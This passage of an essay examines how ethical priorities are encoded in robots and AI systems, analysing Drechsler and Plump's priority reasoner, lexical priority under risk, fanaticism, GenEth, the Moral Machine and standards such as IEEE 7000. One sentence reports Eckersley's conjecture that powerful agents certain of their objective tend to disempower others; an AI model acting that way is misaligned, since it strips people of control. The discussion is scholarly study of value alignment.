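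The robot decides partly by finding the three cases most similar to its situation in a store of cases that contain expert opinions. An experienced elder-care practitioner validated the store. This method is closer to Aristotle's equity than a fixed rule is, because it uses judgements about particular cases. But there are always three nearest cases, however little they resemble the new one, so the robot can give an ordinary-looking recommendation in a situation nobody foresaw. A designer could make the robot report when even the nearest case is very different from the new situation, but would then have to choose what the robot does next by default.

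Allowing a robot to bend rules also changes what engineers can prove about it. If they state exactly when the robot may override a rule, they have written another exception, which they can check like any other. If they leave this to the robot's judgement, they can no longer prove that it obeys the rule. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues suggest proving instead that such a machine always takes certain considerations into account. Such a proof might be useful, but a robot could consider the resident's privacy every time and still give it too little weight.

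In the simulation, whoever configures the robot gives each value a weight from 1 to 10. Ramanayake and Nallur chose 9 for wellbeing and 3 for autonomy. A resident who fears a stranger's camera in her bathroom more than she fears a fall might have wanted those weights reversed.

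## Which value judgements does a priority ordering contain?

A priority ordering depends on more value judgements than the ranking itself. Before a program can apply one, someone must decide how to count violations, how large a danger must be before it matters, and what each word in the rules covers. An ordering still seems to assume less than numerical weights, such as the 9 for wellbeing and 3 for autonomy that Ramanayake and Nallur chose, which also express an opinion. The ordering only determines which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Most people would agree that life matters more than privacy, but few would say that it matters exactly two and a half times as much.

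### How the reasoner compares two actions

Drechsler and Plump's published reasoner is a good place to look for these decisions because it is a short C program with its priorities in a table. They call the priorities illustrative and do not claim that anyone should adopt them. The formulas would work the same way with a different table.

For each property Pᵢ, the value vᵢ(a) is 1 if action a violates the property and 0 if it does not. The program adds up the violations at each priority level Π:

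V_Π(a) = Σ vᵢ(a), over all properties with priority Π

It then compares two actions from the top level down and stops at the highest level Π* where their totals differ. That level decides:

a ≺ b ⇔ V_Π*(a) < V_Π*(b)

As in the aircraft's theorem, ≺ means "ethically better than". Some properties are also marked as hard. If only one of the two actions violates a hard property, the program rejects that action before it checks any of the levels.

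| Property | Priority | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of life | 100 | Do not create substantial danger to human life |
| Avoiding serious harm | 90 | Do not cause serious physical harm |
| Non-discrimination | 80, hard | A rule that nothing may override |
| Autonomy | 70 | Preserve informed individual decisions |
| Non-manipulation | 60 | Do not willfully distort another person's judgement |
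| Truthfulness | 50 | Do not deliberately communicate falsehoods |
| Privacy | 40 | Do not disclose private information without justification |
| Commitments | 30 | Keep explicit commitments unless a higher principle prevails |

Suppose an attacker asks an assistant where somebody is. A true answer would endanger a life, and a false one would violate truthfulness. The two answers already differ at level 100, so the program chooses the lie, though it still records it as a violation. As with the aircraft's landing on a road, this exception to truthfulness follows from the ranking, so people can add or remove a property without rewriting a list of exceptions.

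Drechsler and Plump do not discuss the next few cases, which are invented to see what the formulas imply.

### Life ranks highest and still loses

On a night when it is minus 15 degrees, an assistant that finds beds for homeless people has one bed left, in a women's shelter, and a woman asks for it. To book the bed, the assistant has to use her sex as a criterion, which its developers have labelled as discrimination. Refusing her would endanger her life. The assistant checks the hard rule against discrimination first and refuses her the bed, even though life has the highest number in the table.

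Drechsler and Plump illustrate the hard rule with a milder case, in which a discriminatory action would avoid a minor inconvenience. But their program would reject that action even without the hard mark, because non-discrimination already ranks above inconvenience. The mark can change a decision only when the discriminatory action does better on life or serious harm, the two properties above non-discrimination in the table, so its only effect is to put non-discrimination above them.

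The number 80 has no effect while non-discrimination is the only hard rule. If only one of two actions discriminates, the hard rule determines the choice. Otherwise the two actions are equal on non-discrimination, and some other property determines the choice. A stakeholder who concluded from the 80 that discrimination matters slightly less than serious harm would have misunderstood the policy.

There is a serious case for such a rule. The program depends on labels that somebody supplies, and people have often justified discrimination by claiming that it was necessary for safety. A hard rule still holds when that claim is false, but it also holds when the claim is true, as it is for the woman outside the shelter. Whoever sets the mark decides which error is worse, accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

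### What counts as one violation

Suppose a robot can either take a man out of a burning building by a route on which he will suffer burns and a fracture, or leave him trapped for hours in a safe room, where he will suffer severe psychological harm. A team has given "physical harm" and "psychological harm" the same priority. Each option violates one property, so they tie. A colleague then replaces "physical harm" with two properties, "burns" and "fractures". The escape route now violates two properties and the safe room only one, so the robot leaves the man in the room, although nothing about the fire or the man has changed. Dividing "psychological harm" into "panic" and "lasting trauma" would restore the tie.

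The published table avoids this because no two properties share a level, but it has a related problem. A property is either violated or not, however many people are affected. Suppose the attacker asks which of two buildings is occupied. The truth would send him to a hall with a thousand people, and a lie would send him to a house with one. Both answers endanger life, so they tie at level 100, and they also tie on serious harm. The program goes down the list until it reaches truthfulness, which only the lie violates. It therefore tells the truth and endangers a thousand people instead of one.

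A developer could fix this by counting the people in danger. But then the program would rank putting one person in grave danger above putting two people in slight danger, unless someone also decided how to combine the number of people with the size of the risk.

### How much danger is substantial?

The rule about life concerns "substantial" danger, so someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone on each trip, and its makers decide that this is too small to count. Each trip then complies with the rule. Over 100,000 trips the expected number of deaths is one, and if the trips are independent, the chance of at least one death is

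1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

If the makers describe the year's 100,000 trips as a single plan, the danger is clearly substantial, and the program will rank almost any alternative higher. The ranking therefore depends on whether the planner submits one trip or a year of them.

A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because almost everything a robot does near people carries some risk. Without a threshold, two plans would rarely rank equally on protecting life, so the program would hardly ever reach the rules on privacy or truthfulness. Those lower rules affect decisions only because someone has decided that most dangers are too small to count.

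### Words that already contain the verdict

A health app wants a man to stop smoking and can remind him that his daughter hopes to have him at her wedding. The reminder is true, and it works because it upsets him. The developer has to decide whether upsetting him counts as "distorting" his judgement. If the developer decides that it does and labels the reminder as manipulation, the app will prefer a dry leaflet about lung disease. If not, the two may tie, or the app may prefer the reminder because it is more likely to save his life.

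Two definitions in the table already include the weighing that the ordering is supposed to do. Privacy forbids only unjustified disclosure, so a justified disclosure doesn't violate it. Yet Drechsler and Plump describe an emergency in which revealing a secret prevents serious harm, and their program counts the disclosure as a privacy violation outweighed by a higher priority. The rule about commitments similarly contains an "unless" clause about higher principles. In both cases, whoever applies the label has to settle the conflict before the program compares anything.

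### Can one concern outrank any amount of another?

This kind of priority ordering is lexical, so no amount of a lower-ranked concern can outweigh a higher-ranked one. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same. Many moral views have this structure. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever the consequences, and Cardinal Newman thought a single venial sin worse than any amount of worldly suffering. A more familiar view is that it is wrong to kill someone to spare other people mild headaches, however many people have them. If headaches could add up, some number of them would justify the killing, which many people find unacceptable.

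Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that views that give a rule absolute priority break down when we are not certain what an action will do. Suppose an absolute rule forbids actions of a certain kind, and an action has probability p of being of that kind. If the rule applies whenever p is above zero, it forbids nearly everything, and if it applies only when p is 1, it forbids almost nothing, since hardly anything is certain. The remaining option is to set a threshold t and forbid the action, whatever its benefits, when p is above t.

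With a threshold, two actions can each be permissible while doing both is forbidden. If t is 1 percent, two independent actions that each carry a 0.9 percent risk together carry a risk of about 1.8 percent. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if each of two actions is appropriate whether or not one does the other, doing both is appropriate. The same problem arises for the delivery robot with 100,000 actions.

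One reply is to add up the risks and stop when the total reaches the threshold. Huemer objects with an example about criminal trials. Suppose a court may knowingly accept at most a 10 percent risk of punishing an innocent person, and it convicts only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 10,000. After little more than a thousand convictions, the chance that it has punished at least one innocent person passes 10 percent, and the absolute rule would forbid any further trials. It is also unclear whose risks to add up. If jurors count only their own, two members of the same jury may need different standards of proof because one of them has served before. A company with a fleet of robots would have to decide whether the robots share one allowance for risk or get one each, in which case doubling the fleet would double the permitted risk.

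Another reply limits the risk to each person instead of the total. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war in several ways, each of which saves many more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. A rule that nobody may face more than a 10 percent risk forbids the shot but allows the missile, because each resident has only a 10 percent chance of dying. Forbidding only intended harm, as some versions of double effect do, doesn't help, because someone can intend to harm a person without being sure whether that person is innocent.

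Huemer's own solution is to give every reason a finite weight. If certainly violating a rule has weight W, a probability p of violating it has weight p × W. If a death weighs as much as a million headaches, a 1 in 100,000 risk of death weighs as much as ten headaches. Rights and justice can still weigh a great deal, but enough of something else can outweigh them.

Defenders of lexical priority reply that the trouble comes from the decision theory. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk if they use resources that critics have overlooked. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, develops this defence by scoring each outcome in two dimensions, so that a death scores ⟨−1, 0⟩ and a headache ⟨0, −1⟩. The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. A doctor choosing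 among risky medicines can then prefer the one least likely to kill, which is impossible if every risk of death counts as infinitely bad.

This alone would still forbid a short drive to fetch painkillers for a friend, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. Smith therefore considers ignoring risks below a threshold, and shows that the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose ten pills in a pile of ten million are poisoned, the rest cure headaches, and we ignore any risk below 1 in 2 million. If we count "poisoned" as one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, which is above the threshold, so we may not hand over a random pill. If we count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so we ignore all ten and may hand over the pill. The burns and fractures caused the same difficulty.

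Smith proposes ignoring an outcome only if it would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short, sober drive would need an explanation such as failed brakes. Drawing a poisoned pill from a pile that contains one would need no special explanation, so nobody may ignore that risk, even if it is one in a billion. Dividing an outcome into smaller ones doesn't make any of them more abnormal. Smith concedes that a quite probable outcome could in principle count as abnormal and therefore as negligible.

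This defence makes lexical priority harder to dismiss as incoherent, but Smith does not argue that anything really has such priority. For engineers, the defence replaces one judgement with another. Suppose a robot's camera misses people at random, once in every billion images. If a random miss needs no more explanation than a random poisoned pill, no error rate would be low enough to ignore. If engineers treat each miss as a malfunction that calls for an explanation, they may ignore the risk. Whether the robot may move at all could therefore depend on the definition of "normal".

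### A stranger calls a clinic

Drechsler and Plump accept that a total order may be too rigid and mention weights, partial orders and context-dependent orders as alternatives. An invented case shows how these differ. A man phones a clinic and asks whether a named woman is a patient there. She is, and refusing to answer would reveal it. The clinic's assistant can say yes, which is true but violates her privacy, or no, which is false.

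| Method | Answer | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The published order | Yes | Truthfulness always outranks privacy |
| Numerical weights | Depends on the weights | How many lies one disclosure is worth |
| A partial order that leaves the two properties unranked | None | What the assistant does while the man waits |
| An order that depends on context | No, if privacy comes first in clinics | Which context this call belongs to |
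| Equal priorities, with ties reported | None | Who receives the report, and how fast they must respond |

Numerical weights handle risk smoothly, as Huemer wants, but they require an exchange rate between things that people rarely compare. If the published priorities were weights, two lies would be as bad as endangering a life, but Drechsler and Plump warn that the numbers have no such meaning. An exchange rate that seems sensible today can also fail later. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of a formula that balances total wellbeing against average wellbeing. If new technology allows a much larger population, the total may grow so large that the average no longer affects the result.

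An order that depends on context seems closest to how professionals think, because a nurse and a court witness have different duties of candour. But contexts overlap. The caller might be a paramedic with an unconscious woman in his ambulance, or a violent husband who claims to be one. Choosing the context then decides the case, and most of the decisions may happen in the code that selects between lists, even though the published priorities look unchanged.

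Drechsler and Plump's program reports a tie when two actions have identical totals at every level. They argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give "a false impression of ethical certainty". This is a good policy, but the program didn't report a tie between the hall and the house, because truthfulness broke it. The lack of a warning therefore doesn't mean the order was adequate for the case.

A tie also differs from incomparability, which a partial order allows. Suppose the clinic has promised the woman not to disclose that she is a patient. If truthfulness and privacy tie, the promise breaks the tie and the assistant lies. If the options are incomparable, a small extra consideration need not decide between them. Many hard choices seem to be like this, since people torn between two careers usually stay torn when one employer adds a small bonus.

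### Four reasonable judgements in a circle

Eckersley has a more general reason to distrust complete rankings. Philosophers have proved that some sets of attractive ethical principles are inconsistent, so that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy them all. One of these theorems, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns populations of different sizes. With invented numbers for how well people's lives go, compare:

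- P: a million people at 100.
- Q: the same million at 101, plus an enormous number of other people at 1.
- R: as many people as in Q, all at 2.
- S: as many people as in R, all at 3.

Q seems no worse than P, since the original million are better off and the added people have lives worth living. R seems at least as good as Q if enough people were added, because it removes a huge inequality and nearly everyone gains. S is better than R because everyone is better off. So S is better than P. But many people think that a million flourishing lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, which would mean that S is not better than P. A complete ranking must reject at least one of these four judgements.

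Eckersley proposes that high-stakes systems should represent this conflict as uncertainty. In a partial order, some comparisons have no answer. He proves that at least two of the judgements in such a circle must then be uncertain. If only the comparison of P and S were uncertain, the other three judgements would still imply that S is better, so that comparison would not be uncertain.

Alternatively, a system can assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Eckersley proves that, for a circle of n judgements, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. This is because every complete ranking violates at least one judgement, so the n probabilities add up to at least 1 and cannot all be below 1/n. For the four populations, the system must give at least one judgement a 25 percent or greater chance of being violated.

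These theorems have little bearing on an uncrewed aircraft or a robot in one person's home, which do not choose between populations. Eckersley is concerned with systems that allocate money or doctors' time across a health service, and with open-ended systems that take important actions without their designers' input. He expects similar conflicts between goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but for most of these he offers only a conjecture. He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their objective will tend to disempower others, while uncertain ones mostly will not.

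Circular preferences can affect proofs about small systems too. Dennis notes that one property proved for the robot with Asimov's laws holds only if the preference relations are transitive, meaning that if task A is better than task B and B is better than task C, then A is better than C. Preferences that people supply one pair at a time may not be transitive.

A machine that is uncertain which action is best still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search for a better option, treat the options as equally good or do more research, and he admits that none of these is ideal. If the machine can estimate the probability that each action is best, it could take the most probable one when it leads by some margin, and ask for supervision otherwise. Somebody would have to set that margin. A small margin lets the machine act on weak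 moral evidence, while a large one makes it often ask a supervisor who may be no more certain.

### When one theory outvotes the rest

A designer who cannot decide between ethical theories might let the machine consult several. Under a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness, each theory scores every action, and the machine chooses the action with the best average score, weighted by how plausible each theory is. Suppose five equally plausible theories judge whether a care robot should tell a comforting lie to a frightened patient. Four give the lie +10, and a strict theory gives it −1,000. The average is

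(4 × 10 − 1,000) / 5 = −192

If telling the truth scores zero, the robot tells the truth, even though lying scores higher under four of the five theories. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because a theory can dominate the decision by assigning enormous stakes to it. A lexical rule is an extreme case, because a theory that makes lying infinitely bad determines the average, however implausible the designer thinks that theory is.

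Szabo, Criado and colleagues (2024) write in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* that fanaticism undermines the democratic motive for including several ethical perspectives. They define it mathematically and propose two methods that avoid it. One chooses the action with the highest median score. The other uses a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme scores at both ends before averaging. Both methods would allow the comforting lie, since each gives it a score of +10. Dennis lists fanaticism among the formal properties that developers could check in an ethical reasoner.

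But an extreme score is sometimes right. If three theories give an action +1 and two give it −1,000 because it would probably kill someone, the median is +1 and the machine goes ahead. Replacing the mean with the median stops a fanatical theory from overriding the majority, but it also makes a justified extreme score easier to ignore. The designer must also choose which theories to include, and adding two near-copies of a favoured theory can move the median, much as dividing "physical harm" changed the count.

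### Changing the order to see what happens

The best defence of an explicit priority ordering is that people can inspect it and argue about it. Drechsler and Plump published the priorities and the code that compares them, so anyone can work out by hand that the woman will not get her bed. If a language model had learned the same priorities from its training data, a critic would have to find the case by trial and error and could not point to the line responsible. Drechsler and Plump also suggest keeping successive versions of the specification to record changes of policy.

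However, few people who read the table would see its consequences, as the smart home's rules illustrated. A sensitivity test helps to reveal them. The tester runs a set of cases, records the program's decisions, changes one element of the policy, runs the cases again and lists every decision that changes. The table below does this by hand for five cases: the attacker who asks where someone is, the emergency disclosure, the shelter, the hall and the house, and the caller to the clinic.

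| Change to the published policy | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Non-discrimination is no longer hard | The woman gets the bed |
| Non-discrimination has priority 10 instead of 80, but stays hard | None |
| Privacy ranks above truthfulness | The assistant tells the caller that the woman is not a patient |
| Serious harm ranks above life | None |
| The program counts the people whose lives are in danger | The assistant lies and protects the thousand people in the hall |

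The two rows with no changes have different explanations. The number beside non-discrimination cannot affect any decision, so the designers could delete it. The ranking of life above serious harm can affect decisions, but none of the five cases requires a choice between them. The tester needs another case to check that ranking, perhaps a choice between a small but substantial risk of death and certain paralysis.

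For a policy this small, the tester can also examine every conflict. Seven properties in the table are not hard. For each one, either two actions are equal, only the first violates it, or only the second does, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 patterns. Swapping life and serious harm changes the decision in 486 of these, or 22 percent. Swapping truthfulness and privacy changes it in only six, because those two matter only when the actions tie on the four properties above them. These counts don't measure how often each pattern occurs in use. An assistant that answers a clinic's telephone might meet one of the six every day and never meet any of the 486, so the tester needs to know the clinic to tell where the order will matter.

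The same method works for thresholds, labels and the way properties are divided. A tester could lower the threshold for substantial danger by a factor of ten, or relabel the smoker's reminder as manipulation, and see which recommendations change. The method cannot show that any version is right. But if the program makes the same decision under every seriously proposed order, the people proposing them can accept that decision without agreeing on the order. If the decision changes, someone with the authority to set the order has to choose, but can at least consider a specific case, such as the woman outside the shelter, instead of numbers alone.

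## Who can validate the rules, and against what?

Anyone with the authority to set priorities needs something to check them against. Suppose the team behind the care robot ALMI wants to know whether one minute is the right length of time for the robot to respect a refusal of help. The team could compare the rule with the care provider's written policy on refusals. Someone could then check that policy against a professional code for nurses, the code against national law, and the law against a human-rights treaty. Each of these is also a specification written by people, and can have the same faults as the robot's rules.

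The comparison also becomes less informative towards the top of the chain. Calinescu and colleagues list documents that should inform a robot like ALMI, from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to guidance from British care regulators, and point out that general principles give little guidance on applying them to one machine. Almost everybody accepts that a robot should respect human dignity, so both sides in a dispute about the one-minute ban can appeal to that principle. A nursing code might be precise enough to settle the dispute, but either side could more easily reject it.

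Such a chain can continue forever, return to a document it has already used, or stop at one that people accept without further argument. Engineers have deadlines, so in practice they stop somewhere, and they need to be able to defend where. Scenario checks stop at a person's verdict about a case, such as that a house should evacuate its occupants in a fire. That verdict needs no document to support it, but verdicts about less obvious cases can also be wrong.

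### Adjusting rules and cases to each other

The best-known reply to the regress is that neither rules nor verdicts need to be the final standard, because we can revise each in light of the other. The philosopher John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We begin with considered judgements, those we make calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. We then look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever seems less credible, and continue until the principles and judgements fit together.

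The repair of ALMI's fall rule was one such step. The team judged that an unconscious person should get help, so it changed the rule that prevented this. A principle can also change a judgment. A resident's son might insist that the robot look into the bathroom every ten minutes, then drop the demand after considering the principle that people are allowed to be alone in their own homes and imagining the camera in his own bathroom.

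In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979), Norman Daniels added a third element, the background theories that bear on the principles. For ALMI, these would include medical evidence about how long someone can safely lie on a floor, and an account of when a person is able to refuse treatment. In England and Wales, for example, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions until someone establishes that they cannot, and an unwise decision alone is not enough to establish this. A team that accepted this view would need more evidence than the user's refusal of an ambulance before treating the user as confused.

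This method avoids the regress because people can revise each element in light of the others. It is circular, but not obviously in a bad way. A detective does something similar when checking each witness's story against the rest.

The main objection to reflective equilibrium is that making our moral convictions coherent does not make them credible if they had no credibility at the start. Richard Brandt argued this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), noting that a set of fictions can be coherent too. Two care-robot teams could begin with different judgements about autonomy and both reach equilibrium, one with a one-minute ban and the other with a one-hour ban, and a model checker could verify that each team's robot obeys its own ban.

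Daniels answered that the background theories must have some support independent of the judgements they are used to test. For example, evidence about the dangers of lying on a floor does not depend on anyone's opinion of autonomy, so it can count against a team's views even if they are consistent with each other. I think this requirement rules out many rule sets but leaves more than one. Rawls also described a single person's reflection, whereas a robot's rules affect people with different convictions, so somebody has to decide whose judgements to include.

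### Asking ethicists

Ethicists are an obvious choice. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson built a program that turns ethicists' verdicts into rules. In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), they hold that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles that guide autonomous systems, and that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

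To use GenEth, an ethicist describes a case with two possible actions, scores each action on the duties it satisfies or violates, and says which action is better. The program subtracts one set of scores from the other, then searches for the most general rule that matches the ethicist's verdict in every case so far. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. This automates part of reflective equilibrium, the process of revising principles and judgments until they agree, but the program revises the rule far more often than the ethicist revises a verdict.

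In one example, the choice is whether a car should take control from its driver. GenEth used six cases to derive a rule with five conditions, any one of which is enough to make an action preferable. An action meets one of them if it does better at staying in lane, preventing a collision, or preventing harm to people. The other two conditions concern speeding and the driver's autonomy.

The rule agrees with all six verdicts, but an invented seventh case exposes a flaw. In it, someone steps in front of a car whose driver is staying within the lane and has not reacted. The car can take over and swerve into the next lane, which is empty.

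| Duty | Car takes over and swerves | Driver keeps control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a collision | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Stay in lane | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent harm to people | +2 | −2 | +4 |

Under the rule, swerving is preferable because it does better at preventing harm. But leaving the driver in control is also preferable because it does better at staying in lane, and that condition applies however much harm results. When each action is preferable to the other, GenEth treats them as equally good, so the car could hit the pedestrian without breaking the rule. One of the six original cases was almost the same, but the driver could not change lanes, so staying in lane did not conflict with saving a life. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything and expect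 more cases to refine the rule.

GenEth's developers tested its rules with their own "ethical Turing test", which a program passes if enough of its answers match those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. (The paper reports 28 questions in each domain, but its totals fit only 28 overall.) The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

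This is weaker evidence than it seems. Sixty percent of the questions were cases from which the program had derived its rules. One of the five judges was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it 95 of 112 times, or 85 percent. Agreement was lowest on whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment, which is close to the question ALMI's designers face. Anderson and Anderson suggest that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features would improve the result. It might, but a judge who is told which features are relevant is less likely to notice one that the program lacks.

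Charisi and colleagues add that the familiar objections to Turing's original test apply here too. Even so, the Andersons did more to evaluate their work than many of their colleagues. *Ethics and Trust* (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019), a report on a research seminar, includes Suzanne Tolmeijer's preliminary finding that half of the machine-ethics papers she surveyed had no proper evaluation.

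Ethicists' verdicts may also be unstable. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people the same moral scenarios in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Ethicists may still be better at spotting a missing distinction or a bad argument, which is useful for criticising a rule set but does not make their vote decisive.

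### Asking everybody

The Moral Machine, the largest attempt to ask the public, was a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked whom it should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

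These preferences varied in strength by region. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a group that included much of Latin America. People from countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. A manufacturer that exports machines with one set of rules therefore applies one region's preferences to other regions. Charisi and colleagues call this risk "cultural imperialism", and note that the machines may change the ethics of the society that imports them.

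In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used answers from about 1.3 million visitors to the site to estimate each person's preferences, then combined the estimates into one model. When the car meets a new dilemma, the model predicts how these people would vote, and the car follows the result. The system can handle unforeseen cases without anyone writing a rule, as long as the model can describe them.

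Majorities can also contradict themselves. Suppose ALMI's user has refused help, and three equally large groups of voters rank the options of calling an ambulance (A), ringing a relative (R) and leaving her alone (L):

- First group: A, then R, then L
- Second group: R, then L, then A
- Third group: L, then A, then R

Two thirds of the voters prefer A to R, two thirds prefer R to L, and two thirds prefer L to A. Giving points for each place produces a three-way tie, because every option comes first, second and third once. Somebody has to choose a voting rule and a way to break ties. Seth Baum points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers must also decide, before any vote, who counts as a voter and how to measure what the voters think.

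The Moral Machine's results depended heavily on how it measured preferences. Visitors had to choose which of two groups to spare, so anyone who thought sex or social status should not matter could not say so in a single answer. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered the option of treating people equally, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), most people chose it. The sample was also unrepresentative, since visitors chose to take part and tended to be young, male and educated.

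People's answers also depend on their role. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. A designer may therefore get opposite rules from the same people, depending on whether they are asked as citizens or as customers.

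Better surveys could fix many of these faults, but not the more basic problem that a preference is a fact about the person who has it and does not justify anything to the person harmed. If 60 percent of voters would rather a car hit an old man than a young one, the old man can reasonably ask why, and "most people prefer it" is a weak answer. In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving rejected any distinction by age or sex in unavoidable accidents.

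Defenders of voting can reply that an expert's view also shows only what the expert thinks, and that democracies settle many moral questions by majority. Both points are true, but democracies usually vote after public argument and within limits such as constitutional rights, and the losing side can try again, none of which applies to clicking an answer on a website. Survey results are still useful evidence, because if most people find a proposed rule outrageous, its designers may have overlooked something and will certainly have trouble getting people to accept it.

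### Asking the people who will live with the machine

Most of the people who voted on driverless cars will never encounter a given car, but a care robot affects a small group of people around it every day, so its designers can talk to them. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) set out a way to do this in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, a method that Calinescu and colleagues use in their own process.

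A group first identifies the principles that matter for the machine, which may come from professional codes, ethical theories, religious doctrines or local customs. The group should include ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users. For each principle, it then finds something the machine can detect or do that stands in for it, as assent does for autonomy. Finally, it questions each of the machine's abilities. For example, a camera that can recognise a fall can also film a visitor, so either somebody needs to write a rule about filming or the engineers need to remove the camera.

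This approach draws the most on local knowledge. A carer may know that a patient says no to everything before breakfast, which no ethicist could work out. Charisi and colleagues want users to be able to describe a situation and have the machine report what it would do or show a simulation. Users would then approve behaviour they had seen. This might have stopped the smart home's developers from approving rules that kept people in a burning house. Charisi and colleagues also warn that many users will keep the default settings.

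The people most affected often have only a minor part in setting the rules. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define ALMI's two tasks, cooking and emergencies. But Calinescu and colleagues say the check for assent, which the dispute about refusals depends on, came from their awareness of international AI frameworks. The nine rule sets that Feng and colleagues examined came from professionals and engineers. Some affected people are also hard to consult. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to judge a rule about dementia, and a daughter who speaks for her has interests of her own.

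Users may also disagree with the machine's owner. Charisi and colleagues cite a poll on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink. The answers depended on who owned the robot. If a hospital buys the robot, "the user's preferences" could mean the patient's or the hospital's.

Calinescu and colleagues allow a project to be cancelled when its stakeholders cannot agree. This matters because a group that cannot stop a project has much less power to change it. However, it gives every participant a veto, including one with an eccentric objection, and a developer who fears a veto has a reason to invite agreeable people. Cancellation also harms people who would have wanted a robot, because they go without one when others cannot agree on how it should behave. For example, a woman who falls at night may lie on the floor until morning.

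The group also has no clear way to tell when it has finished, so the discussion probably ends when the money or the participants' patience runs out. Calinescu and colleagues call this an open problem and ask for formal stopping criteria and better methods of deliberation. They report that stakeholders without technical training often propose rules that engineers cannot implement, while engineers miss subtleties in the rules they receive.

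### Standards for the process

Standards bodies could give each team a starting point. In 2021 the engineering association IEEE published its standard 7000, a *Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design*. An organisation that follows it has to study where its system will operate, identify the people affected and the values at stake, rank those values, and turn them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. It also has to consider the system from several ethical perspectives, including consequences, duties and virtues.

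IEEE 7000 does not rank values, however, so two companies can follow it faithfully and put privacy first in one care robot and safety first in another. According to Charisi and colleagues, the British standard BS 8611 similarly identifies the issues that need an ethical decision without prescribing the decision. Leaving these decisions open is reasonable for a document that has to apply to both toys and ambulances, but a certificate of compliance then shows only that a company asked the questions, and an outsider must still check the answers. At the seminar that Fisher and colleagues describe, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that certification can produce trust in a process but not trust that a robot shares one's values.

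When an authority does prescribe the answer, its wording becomes a specification that programmers can misread. Charisi and colleagues describe a plan by Germany's transport ministry for a basic policy for driverless cars, under which property damage "takes always precedence over personal injury". This presumably means that a car should damage property rather than injure a person, but a programmer who took "precedence" to mean "protect this first" would build a car that protects property before people.

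In the European Union, standards have more legal weight. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. The European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the standards, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025.

Critics object that these committees will make moral decisions and present them as technical ones. For example, the Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable", so a standard for judging this will affect how much danger people have to tolerate. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, where the people affected have little influence. Consumer groups and trade unions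 can take part in the European bodies, but national standards organisations hold the votes. Unlike companies, charities usually can't afford to follow years of meetings.

The committees could return the moral choice to an elected body by publishing two or three thresholds, with the harm they expect from each, and letting politicians choose. They would still translate "acceptable risk" into something an engineer can test. Their defenders say that somebody has to do this and that members of parliament don't know how.

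### What an auditor would examine

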